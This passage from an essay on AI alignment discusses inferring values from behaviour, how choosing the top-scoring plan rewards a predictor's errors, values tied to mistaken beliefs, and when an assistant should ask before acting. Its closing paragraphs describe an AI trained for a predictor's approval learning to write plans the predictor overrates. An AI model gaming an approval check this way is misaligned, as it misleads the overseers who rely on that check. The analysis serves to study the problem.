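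Preferring the simpler theory, as scientists usually do with such ties, doesn't help here, because turning the first account into the second takes only two minus signs. It may even make things worse, because real people are neither perfect planners nor their opposites. A true account of Tom has to describe his lapses and biases, so it is longer than any of the three in the table.

People reject the second account because they assume that others mostly get what they aim for and mostly mean what they say. A language model can learn those assumptions from text, which gives it an advantage over a program that only observes behaviour. The theorem shows that such assumptions are needed, but it doesn't show that they are hard to learn.

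Even in ordinary cases, accurate predictions of behaviour may not reveal what a person values. Suppose Lena says she wants to stop smoking but buys a packet every morning. She may want to stop and give in to a craving, or she may enjoy smoking and say what her friends want to hear. Either way, we would expect her to buy a packet tomorrow, so a model could predict her behaviour perfectly without establishing whether it should remind her about the shop or about her plan to quit. The model could ask her, but either explanation could also account for her reply.

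### Picking the option with the highest score

A predictor that is right on average can still be a poor goal for an AI. Suppose a program predicts how much people would value each of 1,000 plans, and an AI carries out the plan with the highest score. Predicted and true value both follow a bell curve, and their correlation is 0.3. The top plan's predicted value would be expected to lie about 3.24 standard deviations above average, but its expected true value would be only 0.3 × 3.24 = 0.97 standard deviations above average.

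A gain of 0.97 is still worth having, but about 170 of the 1,000 plans are better than that, and the top-scoring plan has about a one in six chance of being worse than the average plan. If the score is the true worth plus an unrelated error, then 91% of the top plan's lead in score over the average plan is error (1 − 0.3²). Choosing the top score favors both good plans and overrated ones, and with a correlation this low it mostly favors overrated ones.

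The result can be much worse if the errors have heavy tails, that is, if very large errors are far more common than in a bell curve. Suppose the program is exactly right about 995 of the plans but overrates the other five by 10, 25, 40, 55 and 70 points, where one point is a standard deviation of true worth. The correlation is again 0.3, but the plan overrated by 70 points always gets the highest rating. Because the error is unrelated to the plan's merits, that plan is on average no better than one picked at random.

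| How the AI chooses | True worth, bell-curve errors | True worth, five huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0 |
| Highest score among 10 plans | 0.46 | 1.46 |
| Highest score among all 1,000 | 0.97 | 0 |

A wider search helps when the predictor's errors follow a bell curve. When the predictor instead makes a few huge errors, the AI does well choosing among ten plans, which will rarely include an overrated one, but gains nothing by searching all of them. Both predictors have the same correlation, so this usual measure of accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a predictor makes. This is also the best reply to Barnett. A model can match ordinary people's judgement on nearly every question anyone thinks to ask and still be unsafe as the goal of a powerful search, because the search selects for the exceptions.

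The example assumes that huge errors are unrelated to a plan's worth. The errors could do more harm if the plans least like the training data, where errors are likely to be largest, are also more dangerous than average. A mild form of this problem occurs in training with human feedback, which is one reason such training penalizes the language model for moving far from its original version.

A person who went through the plans from the top down could reject the five overrated ones and choose the sixth, the best of the rest, but only if she could see what was wrong with the first five. Wentworth expects people's failure to see such flaws to be the main way his hopeful scenario fails. People try different kinds of training and keep the systems that seem to work, so they select for systems that look good to them.

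### Values about things people misunderstand

People mostly value things about the world, but their answers to questions about their preferences depend on what they believe about it. In the 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that people value things in their own mental model of the world, many of which they never observe directly. For example, a daughter who wants her mother not to be lonely can't see loneliness, so she judges by how her mother sounds on the phone. A system that perfectly predicted the daughter's satisfaction might learn to keep the mother cheerful during calls, even if she were still lonely.

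To do better, the system has to find what in its model of the world corresponds to the mother's loneliness. That may be possible, since people have written a great deal about loneliness. It's harder when the person's idea corresponds to nothing real. Suppose Mia asks for a diet to clear the toxins from her body, but there are no such toxins. The system could give her the juice she has in mind, improve her health in some other way, or tell her that the toxins don't exist. If it chooses the answer it predicts she'd rate highest, it will probably give her the juice.

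Telling her the truth seems right, since she presumably wants the diet for her health. The right response is less clear for a man who wants prayers said for his dead father. A system that doubted the prayers would work might conclude that he really wants comfort, and offer him a more efficient source of it. He could reasonably be offended. An assistant could arrange the prayers, because he can decide what they are for. A system with the power to rearrange much of the world on people's behalf can't leave so many of these questions open.

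### Are preferences the right target?

Some philosophers and AI researchers think that alignment should aim at something other than preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton object to the idea that human values amount to a ranking of outcomes. Because people often construct their preferences on the spot, a record of them leaves out the values and reasons that produced them. Some options are also hard to compare. Someone who can't decide between becoming a nurse and becoming a cellist may still be undecided after the cello job's pay rises slightly. If she had been indifferent, the raise would have settled it.

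They argue that an AI system should instead follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects would have to agree on. A good doctor doesn't prescribe antibiotics for a cold just because the patient would prefer them, and she doesn't need a full account of the patient's values to know that she shouldn't. Similarly, an assistant that advised Tom about his grandmother's missed pills would have to mention the danger, even if his value profile favoured keeping the peace.

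One reply is that finding norms everyone could accept would still require learning what people want from an assistant, probably through surveys and predictions. People disagree about the norms for doctors, and they'll disagree more about the norms for a new kind of assistant. Defenders of preferences can also say that people have preferences about rules as well as outcomes, so a person who wants her doctor to refuse bad requests prefers a doctor who follows the norm.

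The second reply seems right, but the usual preference data is still inadequate because it contains little about the rules people would want an assistant to follow. A role also limits how much a system has to know. A tax assistant that must be honest, keep records confidential and stay within the law can do its job well with only a rough idea of its client's values.

In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) consider a more basic doubt, that the evolutionary origins of our values may give us reason to question them. For example, natural selection would have favoured caring more about relatives than about strangers, whether or not relatives matter more. If these origins undermine some of our values, a system that predicted and served our values perfectly would repeat our mistakes. But people would have to use other values to decide which ones to distrust, so an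 AI developer who accepted this argument would still need human judgement.

### Uses that need less from a prediction

Predictions can be useful without serving as a system's goal. For example, before a city council closes a street to cars, a model could list objections that shopkeepers, disabled residents and delivery drivers might raise. A false alarm takes only a minute to read, so the model doesn't have to be right very often. But its list does need to include unusual objections, and Pew's simulated polls often left out answers that real people gave. Councils already collect objections from the public, so researchers could run a model on old proposals and count how many of the actual objections it predicts.

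An assistant could also use its predictions to decide when to ask. If a prediction is right with probability p, acting on it without asking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a mistake, and the assistant should ask when that exceeds the cost of an interruption. Suppose an assistant is 80% sure that Lena would accept a different flight, a wrong booking would cost her €200, and she would pay €5 to avoid a question. Booking without asking has an expected cost of 0.2 × €200 = €40, so the assistant should ask. If it is also 80% sure which seat she wants, and she would pay €3 to avoid the wrong one, the expected cost is €0.60, so it should choose without asking.

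This rule works with a mediocre predictor if its confidence is accurate. An assistant that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence will ask a lot of questions but do little harm. If it reported 98% confidence instead, it would book the flight, because it would calculate an expected cost of only €4. The share of simulated people who give an answer is a poor measure of confidence, because Pew's twins often agreed on questions that divided the public. Developers should compare an assistant's stated confidence with how often it is right, separately for each kind of decision.

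Finally, a predictor can check proposals that come from somewhere else. In the example of the 1,000 plans, suppose the AI discards the lower-scoring half and someone picks at random from the rest. With bell-curve errors, the expected true worth is 0.24, compared with 0.97 from taking the top score. With five huge errors, it is 0.79, compared with 0 from taking the top score, because only five of the remaining 500 plans are overrated. Someone who doesn't know which kind of error the predictor makes therefore gives up some benefit if the errors follow a bell curve to avoid losing all of it if a few are huge. People choosing among the remaining plans should do better than a random pick if they can tell good plans from bad ones.

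The check works only while the plans aren't written to pass it. If developers train the AI that writes them to get the predictor's approval, it will learn to write plans that the predictor overrates, and far more than five of the remaining 500 will be bad.
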